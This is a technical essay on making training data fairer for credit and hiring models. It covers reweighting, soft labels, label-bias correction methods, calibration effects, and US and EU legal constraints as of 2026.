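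The consequences can be severe for groups of people. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Few of the blond people were men, so the researchers gave each combination of hair colour and sex the same total weight. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks large enough to fit all the training data had a lower average error, but their error rate on the worst group exceeded 60%. They had apparently memorised the blond men and learned a rule that worked for everyone else. The researchers got much better results for the worst group by discarding examples from the larger groups.

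In resampling, a duplicated row acts like a weight of 2, so its effect should fade in the same way. A deleted row, however, no longer constrains the network. Fair Up- and Down-Sampling and FairWASP both duplicate some rows and remove others, so with a large network any lasting effect would have to come mostly from the removals.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why the weights help at first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small convolutional network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it had learned all these distinctions by about step 70.

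In a simplified mathematical model, the delay between learning the first distinction and the last, divided by the time taken to learn the first, is $\sqrt{R}-1$ without weights, where $R$ is the ratio of common to rare examples. For $R=10$ this is 2.2. Suitable weights reduce it to 0.13 and keep it below 0.42 however large $R$ becomes. The learner reaches the same final state with or without weights, so the fairness of a data owner's reweighted file may depend on when someone else stops training.

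The modeller could change the loss function instead. *Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the network's outputs by a different factor for each group before calculating the loss. This changes the boundary even when the network fits every row. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes had 100 times as many examples as others, the method raised accuracy on the worst class from 21.5% to 57.2%. But a data owner cannot put this factor into a file of features, labels and weights, so the modeller must cooperate.

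### Why weighted pairs keep their target

The FairScoreTransformer's file also contains weights, but their effect should not fade in this way, because each $x$ appears with both labels. A pair with weights of 0.7 on label 1 and 0.3 on label 0 is equivalent to a soft label of 0.7, so its log loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.7. The loss on a single hard label keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in that label, but moving the pair's prediction from 0.7 towards 1 adds more weighted loss on the copy with label 0 than it removes on the other copy. A larger network cannot fit both copies perfectly either, because it must give the same prediction for both.

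Zhai and colleagues' theorem does not apply to such a file. It requires linearly independent rows, but the two copies of a person are identical apart from their labels. It also requires the training loss to reach zero, which is impossible when the labels contradict each other.

Only the ratio of the two copies' weights affects the target. Weights of 1.4 and 0.6 give the same target of 0.7 as weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so a sample weight of 2 has no effect once the network can match every soft label. Soft labels therefore still affect what an overparameterised network learns, but sample weights may not. Reweighing may still have an effect if the data has only a few coarse features, so that many people share the same $x$ but have different labels. The network then learns the weighted share of positives among them.

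This result is derived, not experimental. Wei and colleagues tested their weighted pairs with logistic regression, boosted trees and linear support vector machines, but not with neural networks. The derivation also covers only the minimum on the training rows. A network might stop training before it reaches that minimum, or it might predict poorly for new people. The second problem should be smaller with soft labels than with hard ones, because the owner calculates soft labels with a formula and they contain no random outcomes for the network to memorise.

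The closest recent evidence comes from Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*. They studied last-layer retraining, in which a modeller keeps a trained network fixed and refits only its final linear layer on a small new dataset. This layer often cannot separate the classes, so it has to compromise, and weights continue to work. But the usual weight, the ratio of common to rare examples, is too small. Let $\pi$ be the rare class's share and $\kappa$ the number of dimensions divided by the number of rows. For data from two bell-shaped clusters and a squared loss, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

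$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\kappa}{2\pi-\kappa}$$

With $\pi=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.2$, the right weight is 7, while the class ratio is only 4. If $\kappa$ reaches 0.4, no weight is large enough.

Stromberg and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, 21% of whom had straight hair. With only 20 rows for retraining, their larger weight gave a much lower error for the worse-off class than the usual ratio did. With 1,000 rows, neither formula matched the best weight exactly. These experiments support the idea that weights matter when a model cannot satisfy every label, but they don't test pairs of opposite labels. The model in them cannot separate the data because it is small.

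### Guarantees for models the owner did not choose

The bound on the gap so far depends on how well the modeller's model fits the soft labels. Sohn and colleagues ask what a data owner can promise before knowing which models people will use. In their method, the owner trains a data-altering network together with a classifier, and users then train any models they like on the altered data.

They measure unfairness by the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation $\rho$, the highest possible correlation between a function of the predictions and a function of the protected attribute. It ranges from 0, when the predictions and the attribute are independent, to 1. They convert it into a distance, $d=\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, which they also use to compare two models' predictions.

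Let $I$ be the reduction in unfairness for the owner's classifier $h$ and $I_k$ the reduction for user $k$'s model $h_k$. Their Theorem 2 gives the lower bound

$$I_k \;\ge\; I-B_k-d(h,h_k)-\frac{C_k}{\lambda}$$

$B_k$ is how much more unfair the owner's type of model was than the user's on the original data. The distance $d(h,h_k)$ measures how much the two models disagree on the changed data. $C_k$ grows with the size of the permitted changes to features and labels, and with how much worse the user's type of model fits the original data. The owner can reduce the effect of $C_k$ by choosing a larger $\lambda$, which sets how much fairness counts in the owner's training.

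The result has several conditions:

- The owner's class of models must contain the user's. A large neural network can imitate most continuous models, which is why the owner uses one.
- Small changes in the features may cause only limited changes in the predictions. Decision trees can violate this, because their predictions jump at each split.
- Both sides use the same loss function. Logistic loss qualifies, and log loss on probabilities does if the model keeps them away from 0 and 1.
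- New applicants' features must go through the same transformation as the training data.

If these conditions hold, users may also build new features from the ones they receive, as long as the resulting models stay in the owner's class. The guarantee no longer holds if they add data from other sources.

The bound is demanding in practice. Suppose that $B_k$ and $C_k$ are both zero and the owner has reduced the correlation by 0.2. The user's model is guaranteed to be at least as fair as before only if $d(h,h_k)\le0.2$, which requires a correlation of at least 0.98 between the two models' predictions. If both models approve half of all applicants, they must agree on 99% of them. Two good models trained on the same data often agree less than that. The theorem therefore shows that it helps if the owner and the user both fit the new data accurately, but it will rarely provide this guarantee for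 a particular model.

Sohn and colleagues tested their method on three American census datasets, with tasks such as predicting income or public health insurance, and with five kinds of user model: random forests, a linear classifier with kernel features, nearest neighbours, a neural network and boosted trees. In general, their method gave slightly better trade-offs between fairness and predictive performance than four other pre-processing methods, including reweighing. Fairness usually varied less between user models when they left out the boosted trees, as the condition on small changes would suggest.

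Changing the labels as well as the features also made the disparity vary less across models. On the insurance data, which were the hardest to predict, the standard deviation of the disparity across the five models fell from 0.287 to 0.181 with the smallest permitted changes to the features, and from 0.128 to 0.115 with the largest.

A test on photographs shows how poorly fairness can transfer when the owner tailors the data to one model. The task was again to recognise blond hair, with equalized odds between men and women as the goal. The users' network had the same design as the owner's but was half as wide. Sohn and colleagues compared their method with FAAP, which alters images to make an already trained network fairer without retraining it. At the smaller of the two amounts of change allowed, FAAP reduced the violation of equalized odds by 0.190 for the owner's network and by approximately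 zero for the users'. The method of Sohn and colleagues reduced it by 0.117 for the owner's network and by 0.229 for the users', from a starting value of 0.342.

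## What justifies replacing the recorded labels?

The fair soft labels differ from what the bank recorded, so they need a justification even if a model reproduces them perfectly. There are two ways to justify them, and they start from opposite views of the bank's record.

According to the *correction argument*, the recorded labels are wrong because loan officers marked some creditworthy women as bad risks, so the new labels fix an error. According to the *policy argument*, the recorded labels are accurate and the women in the file did repay less often, perhaps because they earned less. But the bank wants its future decisions to meet a fairness requirement, so it looks for the scores that do so with the least loss.

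The two arguments require different tests. Suppose a file contains 100 women, of whom the officers recorded 40 as creditworthy, and a new model approves those 40 and 20 more. Its accuracy against the recorded labels is 80%. If the officers misjudged those 20 women, the model classifies everyone correctly, and the bank should test it against the true labels, which it rarely has. If the record is correct, the 20 extra loans go to women who will default. The recorded labels are then the right test, and the drop in accuracy is real and the data owner should report it.

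### A model of biased labelling

Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, turn the correction argument into a mathematical model. They assume that each person has a true probability of a positive label, $y_{\text{true}}(x)$, and that these probabilities satisfy a fairness constraint such as demographic parity. In the model, a biased labeller who tries to be accurate produces the recorded labels, with probabilities $y_{\text{bias}}(x)$. They assume that this labelling is the closest to the truth, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, of all labellings with the same amount of unfairness.

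This assumption determines the form of the bias. If the functions $c_k$ express the fairness constraints, then

$$y_{\text{bias}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; y_{\text{true}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k\lambda_k\,c_k(x,y)\Big)$$

For demographic parity, $c_k(x,0)=0$, and $c_k(x,1)$ is $1/\Pr(G_k)-1$ for members of group $G_k$ and $-1$ for everyone else, so the exponential multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. If the bias halves women's odds, a woman with a true probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) has a recorded probability of 0.67 (2 to 1), and a true probability of 0.5 is recorded as 0.33. Changing the minus sign in the exponent to a plus recovers the true probabilities from the recorded ones.

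Weights can make this correction without changing any labels. To double women's odds, the data owner gives women's positive rows a weight of 2/3, their negative rows 1/3, and all men's rows 1/2. If the officers recorded 30 of 90 women with identical features as positive, the positive rows have a total weight of $30\times2/3=20$ and the negative rows $60\times1/3=20$, so a learner predicts the true probability of 0.5.

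The owner does not know the factor, so Jiang and Nachum search for it:

1. Start with every $\lambda_k=0$ and train a classifier on the unweighted data.
2. For each group, measure the classifier's positive rate minus the overall positive rate.
3. Multiply this gap by a step size and subtract the result from $\lambda_k$, so that $\lambda_k$ rises for a group with too few positive predictions.
4. Set $\tilde w=\exp(\sum_k\lambda_k)$, summing over the groups to which the person belongs. Give positive rows the weight $\tilde w/(1+\tilde w)$ and negative rows the weight $1/(1+\tilde w)$.
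5. Retrain and return to step 2.

The method was run for 100 rounds with a step size of 1. The equal opportunity constraint depends on the true labels, so the method uses the recorded labels as a substitute.

The paper's first theorem states that training on the weighted record is equivalent to training on the true labels with a different mix of people. In the example, the 90 women with a recorded rate of 1/3 have a total weight of 40. Another 90 women with a recorded rate of 2/3 would count for more, with a total weight of 50. A flexible learner can fit both sets of women, but a simple one may fit the second set better.

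The second theorem says how close a flexible learner gets. It assumes that the factors are correct, that the probabilities vary smoothly with $D$ features, and that the learner minimises weighted squared error over all sufficiently smooth functions. For large enough $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean squared difference from the true probabilities is then at most

$$C_0\,\log(2/\delta)^{1/(2+D)}\;n^{-1/(4+2D)}$$

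With ten features, the exponent on $n$ is $-1/24$, so halving this bound takes about 17 million times as much data. Jiang and Nachum also give a version that depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which may be much lower. Neither version helps if the true probabilities do not satisfy the constraint.

They tested the method with logistic regression on five datasets and four fairness measures. It had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 comparisons. The results for demographic parity, compared with ordinary training and with a separate threshold for each group, were:

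| Dataset | Ordinary: error | Violation | Group thresholds: error | Violation | Weights: error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.41% | 0.035 | 9.70% | 0.007 | 9.63% | 0.006 |
| COMPAS | 31.49% | 0.205 | 32.53% | 0.020 | 35.44% | 0.016 |
| Communities and crime | 11.62% | 0.421 | 32.06% | 0.065 | 30.06% | 0.011 |
| German credit | 24.85% | 0.077 | 24.85% | 0.035 | 25.15% | 0.014 |
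| Census income | 14.15% | 0.117 | 16.60% | 0.013 | 16.51% | 0.004 |

These error rates count disagreements with the recorded labels, which the method assumes to be biased. The extra 18 points of error on the crime data could be mistakes by the new model or corrections of mistakes in those labels, and there is no way to tell which from the experiment.

Jiang and Nachum also ran a test on handwritten digits, where the true labels were known. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2" and required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, which is the true rate. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 97.00%, compared with 88.18% for ordinary training and 97.85% for training on the true labels. The label errors did not follow the exponential form, which multiplies the odds of a label. A clear 7 has almost no chance of being a 2, so multiplying those odds would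 leave them close to zero. The method therefore worked well despite a kind of bias it does not assume, but it had been given the true rate of 2s, and a bank would not know the equivalent rate.

### When a fairness constraint can undo the bias

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask when training on a biased record can still produce the best classifier for the true labels. In their model, the best classifier approves the same share $p$ of each group, and each person's true label differs from the classifier's prediction with the same probability $\eta$, whatever their features. The best classifier therefore has the same true positive rate for both groups in the population. They also assume that the record is accurate for the advantaged group.

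The disadvantaged group's data can be wrong in two ways. Positive examples may be missing, because each is kept only with probability $\beta_{POS}$ (each negative example is kept with probability $\beta_{NEG}$). Labellers may also flip each remaining positive label to negative with probability $\nu$.

Suppose that women are a quarter of the applicants, $p=1/2$ and $\eta=0.1$, and that officers flip half of the women's positive labels. Of the women whom the bank should approve, 90% have a positive true label, but only 45% have a positive recorded label. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that rejects every woman.

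An equal opportunity constraint prevents the classifier from rejecting every woman. That would give women a true positive rate of zero, so the classifier would have to reject every man as well. Men are three quarters of the data, so this would cause far too many errors. The best classifier also satisfies the constraint on the biased record. Because the officers flipped women's labels without regard to their features, the best classifier still approves 90% of the women with a positive recorded label, the same as for men.

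Blum and Stangl prove that the most accurate classifier under this constraint is the best classifier for the true labels if two inequalities hold, where $r$ is the disadvantaged group's share:

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_{NEG}\big]>0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{NEG}-\eta\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu)\big]>0$$

If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone looks better on the biased data, and if the second fails, approving everyone looks better. When $r\le1/4$ and $\eta<1/3$, or $r\le1/3$ and $\eta<1/4$, both conditions hold for any amount of bias short of erasing all positives or all negatives. The result assumes unlimited data.

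Equalized odds does not work when labellers flip labels. In the example, the best classifier approves 10% of the men and 37% of the women whose recorded labels are negative, because many of those women have a positive true label. The classifier therefore violates equalized odds on the recorded labels, so the constraint excludes the classifier that the bank wants. If examples are missing but no labels are flipped, equalized odds works under the same conditions as equal opportunity.

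In Blum and Stangl's model, demographic parity can correct for flipped labels but not for missing examples, although they describe it as inadequate for both. If half of the women's positive examples disappear and $\eta=0$, the best classifier approves a third of the women left in the data but half of the men, which violates demographic parity. Flipping labels leaves the features unchanged, so the best classifier still approves half of each group, and demographic parity recovers it under the same condition as equal opportunity.

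Reweighting multiplies the weight of the women's positive rows until their ratio of positives to negatives matches the men's. If a share $q$ of the men have positive labels, the factor for flipped labels is

$$Z=\frac{1-q(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-q)}$$

In the example, $q=0.5$ and $\nu=0.5$, so $Z=3$. Among the women whom the bank should approve, positive rows now outweigh negative ones by 1.35 to 0.55, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way approves them.

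Reweighting corrects either kind of bias alone but can fail when they occur together. Suppose there are 800 women, 200 of them with positive true labels, and $\eta=0$. Two thirds of the 600 negative examples go missing, and officers flip half of the positive labels. The file then contains 400 women, 100 of them labelled positive. The positive rate is still 25%, the same as for men, so reweighting does nothing. But half of the women the bank should approve now have negative labels, and with slightly more bias, ordinary training would reject them all. Equal opportunity still recovers the best classifier.

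### Methods that look for wrong labels

A data owner can also try to find individual errors. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) trains an ensemble of classifiers and looks for people whose recorded label disagrees with the majority vote. If only two of ten classifiers vote for the recorded label, its margin is $(2\times2-10)/10=-0.6$, and a more negative margin suggests a more likely error. Fair-OBNC goes through these labels starting with the most negative margin and flips one only if this brings the groups' positive rates closer together. It stops when the rates are close enough, it has flipped a set maximum number of labels, or the remaining margins are not negative enough.

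To find out whether it flips the right labels, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a bank fraud dataset in which they first shuffled the age column, so that fraud had no relation to age. They then flipped some labels of people aged 50 or over, ran several methods, and counted how many labels matched the originals. These are the results when they flipped only negative labels, averaged over 50 settings of each method:

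| Share of the older group's negative labels flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (approximate) | 0.975 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Correction without fairness | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.813 |
| Massaging | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.899 |
| Fair-OBNC | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.924 |

The first row follows from the design, since the two age groups are about the same size and only about 1% of cases are fraud. By this measure, massaging was no better than leaving the errors in place. It equalised the groups partly by flipping correct labels of younger people. Fair-OBNC removed about a quarter of the errors at the highest noise rate. When the researchers flipped positive labels instead, both methods found almost none of the errors.

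Models trained on Fair-OBNC's labels had much more equal positive rates than models trained on the noisy labels, but detected fraud slightly less well. In this test, the true labels satisfied demographic parity by construction, so moving the noisy labels towards parity also moved them towards the true labels.

Sengamedu and Pham, in *FAIRLABEL*, instead assume that a model trained only on the majority group can identify which negative labels in the minority should be positive. They apply this model to the minority and change a negative label to positive wherever the model predicts a positive. In tests on artificial data with known bias, 86.7% of the corrections were right, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on everyone. The method also flipped slightly more labels wrongly.

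FairLabel assumes that a woman and a man with the same features deserve the same label, though it does not require the groups to have equal positive rates overall. Blum and Stangl deliberately avoid this assumption. They point out that if it were true, a bank could learn its rule from the men's records alone, and the bias in the women's records would not matter.

### Label bias or a real difference?

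All these methods need an assumption about the truth because the true labels cannbe inferred from the recorded data alone. Suppose that a file lists 60% of men and 40% of women as creditworthy. Perhaps 60% of the women are creditworthy too, and the officers recorded a third of those creditworthy women as not creditworthy, regardless of their features. Or perhaps the officers made no mistakes and only 40% of the women are creditworthy. Let $s(x)$ be the recorded positive rate for women with features $x$. The true rate is $1.5\,s(x)$ in the first case and $s(x)$ in the second. Both cases produce the same features, groups and labels with the same probabilities, so neither more data nor a better statistical test could distinguish them.

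The data can sometimes rule out a particular kind of bias. If 90% of the women with certain features have positive labels, the officers cannot have flipped a third of the positives to negative at random, because the true rate would be 135%. This check is impossible under Jiang and Nachum's model, because as long as the recorded probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, some factor applied to women's odds will give valid probabilities with the same average as men's. One can therefore use the model to attribute any gap to bias, including a real one.

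The assumed form of the bias also affects who benefits from the correction:

| Recorded positive rate | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate if officers flipped a third of positives | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| True rate if bias halved the odds | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Evidence for the correction argument therefore has to come from outside the training data. Blum and Stangl mention experiments on how people score résumés from different groups, and alleged crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The argument is easier to make when the label is an opinion, such as an officer's decision, than when it is an event, such as a missed payment.

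Labels that record events are missing for some people, however. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues note that organisations often fill this gap by recording the decision as the outcome, so a refusal becomes a negative label. A bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would lose money on any who defaulted.

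### Changing labels when the record is right

The policy argument avoids this problem because it does not depend on any recorded outcome being wrong. The FairScoreTransformer, which minimises the loss against the recorded outcomes subject to a fairness constraint, fits this argument well. Whoever adopts the policy still has to defend it, including the fairness measure and the size of the permitted gap.

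A bank that trains its own model could apply the policy during training instead. Publishing transformed data makes more sense if the owner does not control the training or if, as Xiong and colleagues point out, several users will train different models on the same dataset. The owner then transforms the data once, but every user has to accept the owner's choice of fairness measure, even if it suits their application badly.

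They also need to know what they have received. A lender who took the soft labels for repayment rates could set interest rates or reserves wrongly. The owner should tell recipients:

- that the labels are training targets, and which method and fairness constraint produced them;
- which groups the owner compared, and whether the model should use group membership as a feature;
- which population and period the data describe;
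- whether the constraint applies to average scores or to decisions at a particular threshold;
- that they should validate on the new labels and should not recalibrate the model on original outcomes;
- how much accuracy the transformation costs on the recorded outcomes.

Part of this will become a legal requirement for some recipients in the European Union. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data governance for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring of individuals, and this governance must cover the data's origin and the operations used to prepare it. A company that receives relabelled data therefore needs to be told about the relabelling so that it can document it.

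### Is this training on falsified data?

Jiang and Nachum object that changing labels or features could be seen as training on falsified data, which may have legal implications. They cite *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a law review article by Barocas and Selbst. Xiong and colleagues likewise say that altering customers' or patients' attributes or labels may be unethical or even illegal in finance and healthcare. They name European data protection law and American health privacy law, but no specific provision. Both groups propose leaving every label as it is and changing only the weights.

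This protects the stored record, but it does not change what the model learns. In the example with 90 identical women, 30 of them with positive labels, the weights of 2/3 and 1/3 produce a training loss of

$$-20\log q-20\log(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the model's prediction. Giving all 90 women a soft label of 0.5 and a sample weight of 4/9 produces exactly the same expression. If it is misleading to teach a model that half of these women were accepted when the record says a third, it is equally misleading to do so with weights.

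The equivalence also holds in reverse, so using weights does not guarantee that the record stays intact. The FairScoreTransformer's file contains only hard labels and weights, but it lists every person once as a repayer and once as a defaulter, so one of the two rows is always false. FairWASP avoids false labels, but because its weights are whole numbers, it leaves some customers out and repeats others.

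Weighting the original rows still has some advantages. It puts no false statement in anyone's file, and anyone can restore the original data by deleting the column of weights. Weighting also cannot add evidence that was never recorded. If the bank never accepted a woman with certain features, there is no positive row to weight more heavily, whereas a soft label could assign her any probability. However, weights may lose their effect in a large neural network that fits every row, while soft labels should keep theirs.

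Altered labels are a false record if their owner presents them as what happened, for example in a column called "repaid". The owner can avoid this by storing them in a column called "training target" and keeping the original data unchanged alongside a description of the method. Xiong and colleagues note that keeping separate versions of a large dataset can be costly, but soft labels add only one number per person.

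### United States law

American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group disproportionately without a legitimate justification. A model with very unequal approval rates may expose a company to a disparate impact claim, but changing labels by group to equalise those rates may expose it to a disparate treatment claim. Using weights could create the same problem, because they also depend on the group.

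Computer scientists often use "disparate impact" to mean only a difference in rates between groups. Sengamedu and Pham, for example, refer to the four-fifths rule, a federal employment guideline under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. In a legal claim, however, a company can defend a practice that produces such a difference by showing a legitimate reason for it.

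Whether disparate impact claims are allowed depends on the statute. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the Supreme Court has allowed such claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, and under the Fair Housing Act. A plurality of the justices has also allowed them for age discrimination in employment. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which covers lending, allows them.

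Since 1977, the regulation that implements ECOA had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. The CFPB's 2026 rule reverses this. The agency argues that the Act lacks the effects-based language that the Supreme Court relied on for other statutes, and concludes that ECOA does not authorise disparate impact liability. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement.

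The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* describes the rule as a break with 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its powers. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*.

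If the rule survives, a lender has less reason to relabel ordinary credit data to avoid liability under ECOA. Mortgage lenders and employers could still face disparate impact claims under the other statutes. The ban on disparate treatment remains in all these areas.

The most relevant employment case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Title VII also forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. It is less clear whether this ban covers the labels on which an employer trains a model.

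Relabelling is probably easier to defend if the model cannot use group membership. In the earlier example with original scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, two applicants with the same score of 0.5 received soft labels of 0.3 and 0.7 because they belonged to different groups. A model that reproduces those labels openly treats people differently by group. If the model cannot use the group, applicants with the same features get the same score, and group membership affects only the preparation of the data. An opponent could still argue that the company chose the targets because of race or sex. Outside evidence that the original labels were biased would also help the company, which could then say that it was making the labels more accurate and not favouring anyone.

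### European Union law

A data owner in the European Union may not be allowed to use the protected attribute, because data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank that relabels by sex has to follow only the ordinary rules on personal data.

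The AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data when they needed it to correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. These added groups may process the data only if the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not oblige them to look for bias.

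The European data protection authorities had advised in January 2026 that the processing should remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, as National Law Review reported. The final text limits it to what is strictly necessary and sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
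- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the special-category data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

The ban on sharing matters most for relabelling because the data owner and the modeller may be different organisations. An owner who relabels by ethnicity cannot pass on the ethnicity column, so the model cannot use it as a feature. Removing the column may not hide a person's group, however. Reweighing gives each combination of group and label its own weight, so a row's label and weight usually reveal the group. Soft labels calculated for a model that uses the group can reveal it too, as with the two applicants whose identical scores became 0.3 and 0.7. Soft labels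 calculated only from the other features are safer because people with the same features get the same label whatever their group.

If the population changes after the bank has deleted the ethnicity data, the bank can no longer check whether the old soft labels still give equal averages, and it may need to collect the data again.

Article 4a also refers only to providers and deployers of AI systems and models, so an organisation that publishes a dataset without supplying or using any AI system may need a different legal basis. The article concerns only the use of the data. Anti-discrimination law determines whether a bank may then give different scores to similar applicants from different groups.

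Article 4a, which permits processing the data, is in a chapter of the Act that already applies. The data governance requirements that this permission supports start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product safety law.

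## What happens to calibration?

A model that fits its soft labels well is calibrated to what Wei and colleagues call the transformed outcome, $Y'$, rather than to the recorded outcome. The transformed outcome equals 1 with probability $r'(x)$, so by construction 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have $Y'=1$. The share of them who repaid their loans may be quite different, and Wei and colleagues do not require the two to match.

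In the example with original scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the soft labels are 0.7 and 0.3 in both groups. The recorded repayment rates are:

| Soft label | Group 1 | Group 0 | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The scores are 20 percentage points too low for everyone in group 1 and 20 points too high for everyone in group 0. A bank that checks calibration on both groups together misses these errors because they cancel out, and 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repaid.

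Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain why calibration within each group matters to the person using the score. A loan officer who learns that a score of 0.7 means a 90% chance of the predicted outcome in one group and a 50% chance in the other has an incentive to treat the two groups differently, and may bring back the disparity that the data owner removed.

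### Recalibration restores the old scores

Modellers often recalibrate a finished model by fitting a curve that converts its scores into observed frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls. If the bank recalibrates each group separately using the original outcomes, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.9 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 0, and a score of 0.3 becomes 0.5 in group 1 and 0.1 in group 0. This restores the original scores and the 0.4 gap between the group averages.

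The same happens whenever the constraint is mean score parity and the model can use the group. Everyone in a group then has the same multiplier $\mu$, and the transformation keeps their scores in order, so each new score comes from exactly one old score. The equation behind the transformation even gives the old score directly:

$$r = r' + \mu\, r'(1-r')$$

For group 1, $\mu=20/21$, so a soft label of 0.7 converts back to $0.7+\frac{20}{21}\times0.21=0.9$. If the data owner publishes $\mu$ for each group, recipients can recover the original scores without any new outcome data.

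Fitting a single curve for everybody changes nothing in this example, since the scores already pass the overall check, but in other cases it can bring back a gap between groups. In the earlier example where a threshold created a gap in approvals, the soft labels were 0.45 and 0.35 in group 1, and 0.70 and 0.10 in group 0. No score occurs in both groups, so isotonic regression would restore all four original scores, along with the 15.5-point gap in the averages, without using the group.

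Recalibration can also widen gaps between groups in models trained on ordinary data. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Platt scaling with one curve for all patients improved overall calibration but increased the differences in calibration between groups. *KAISEN* (2026) tests a separate Platt curve for each group on models for 16 diseases, each trained three times. Such a curve can lower a group's calibration error and still widen the gap in error rates between groups. Over the 48 runs, these curves reduced violations of equalized odds no more reliably than a coin flip.

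### How weights change the odds

Sample weights also move a model's predictions away from the recorded rates. Suppose that the model can use the group, and that positive rows in group $a$ have weight $w(a,1)$ and negative rows $w(a,0)$. Among people in the group with original score $r$, positives and negatives now count in the ratio $r\,w(a,1)$ to $(1-r)\,w(a,0)$. A learner that fits the weighted data therefore predicts odds of

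$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{w(a,1)}{w(a,0)}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}$$

In the file of ten job applicants, the recorded odds are 2 to 3 for women (40%) and 4 to 1 for men (80%). Reweighing multiplies women's odds by 2.25 and men's by 0.375, which makes both 3 to 2, so a model that uses only sex predicts 60% for everyone.

With more features, the average scores usually don't meet at 60%, because multiplying odds moves some scores further than others. For example, suppose that each sex consists of two equally common kinds of applicant, and that the recorded rates are still 40% and 80%:

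| Applicant | Original score | Score after reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| Woman | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Man | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| Man | 0.7 | 0.47 |

The averages are now 52% for women and 62% for men. Reweighing has closed about three quarters of the gap, but none of the four scores matches the recorded rate. If a woman and a man both had a recorded chance of 70%, the woman now has a score of 0.84 and the man has a score of 0.47.

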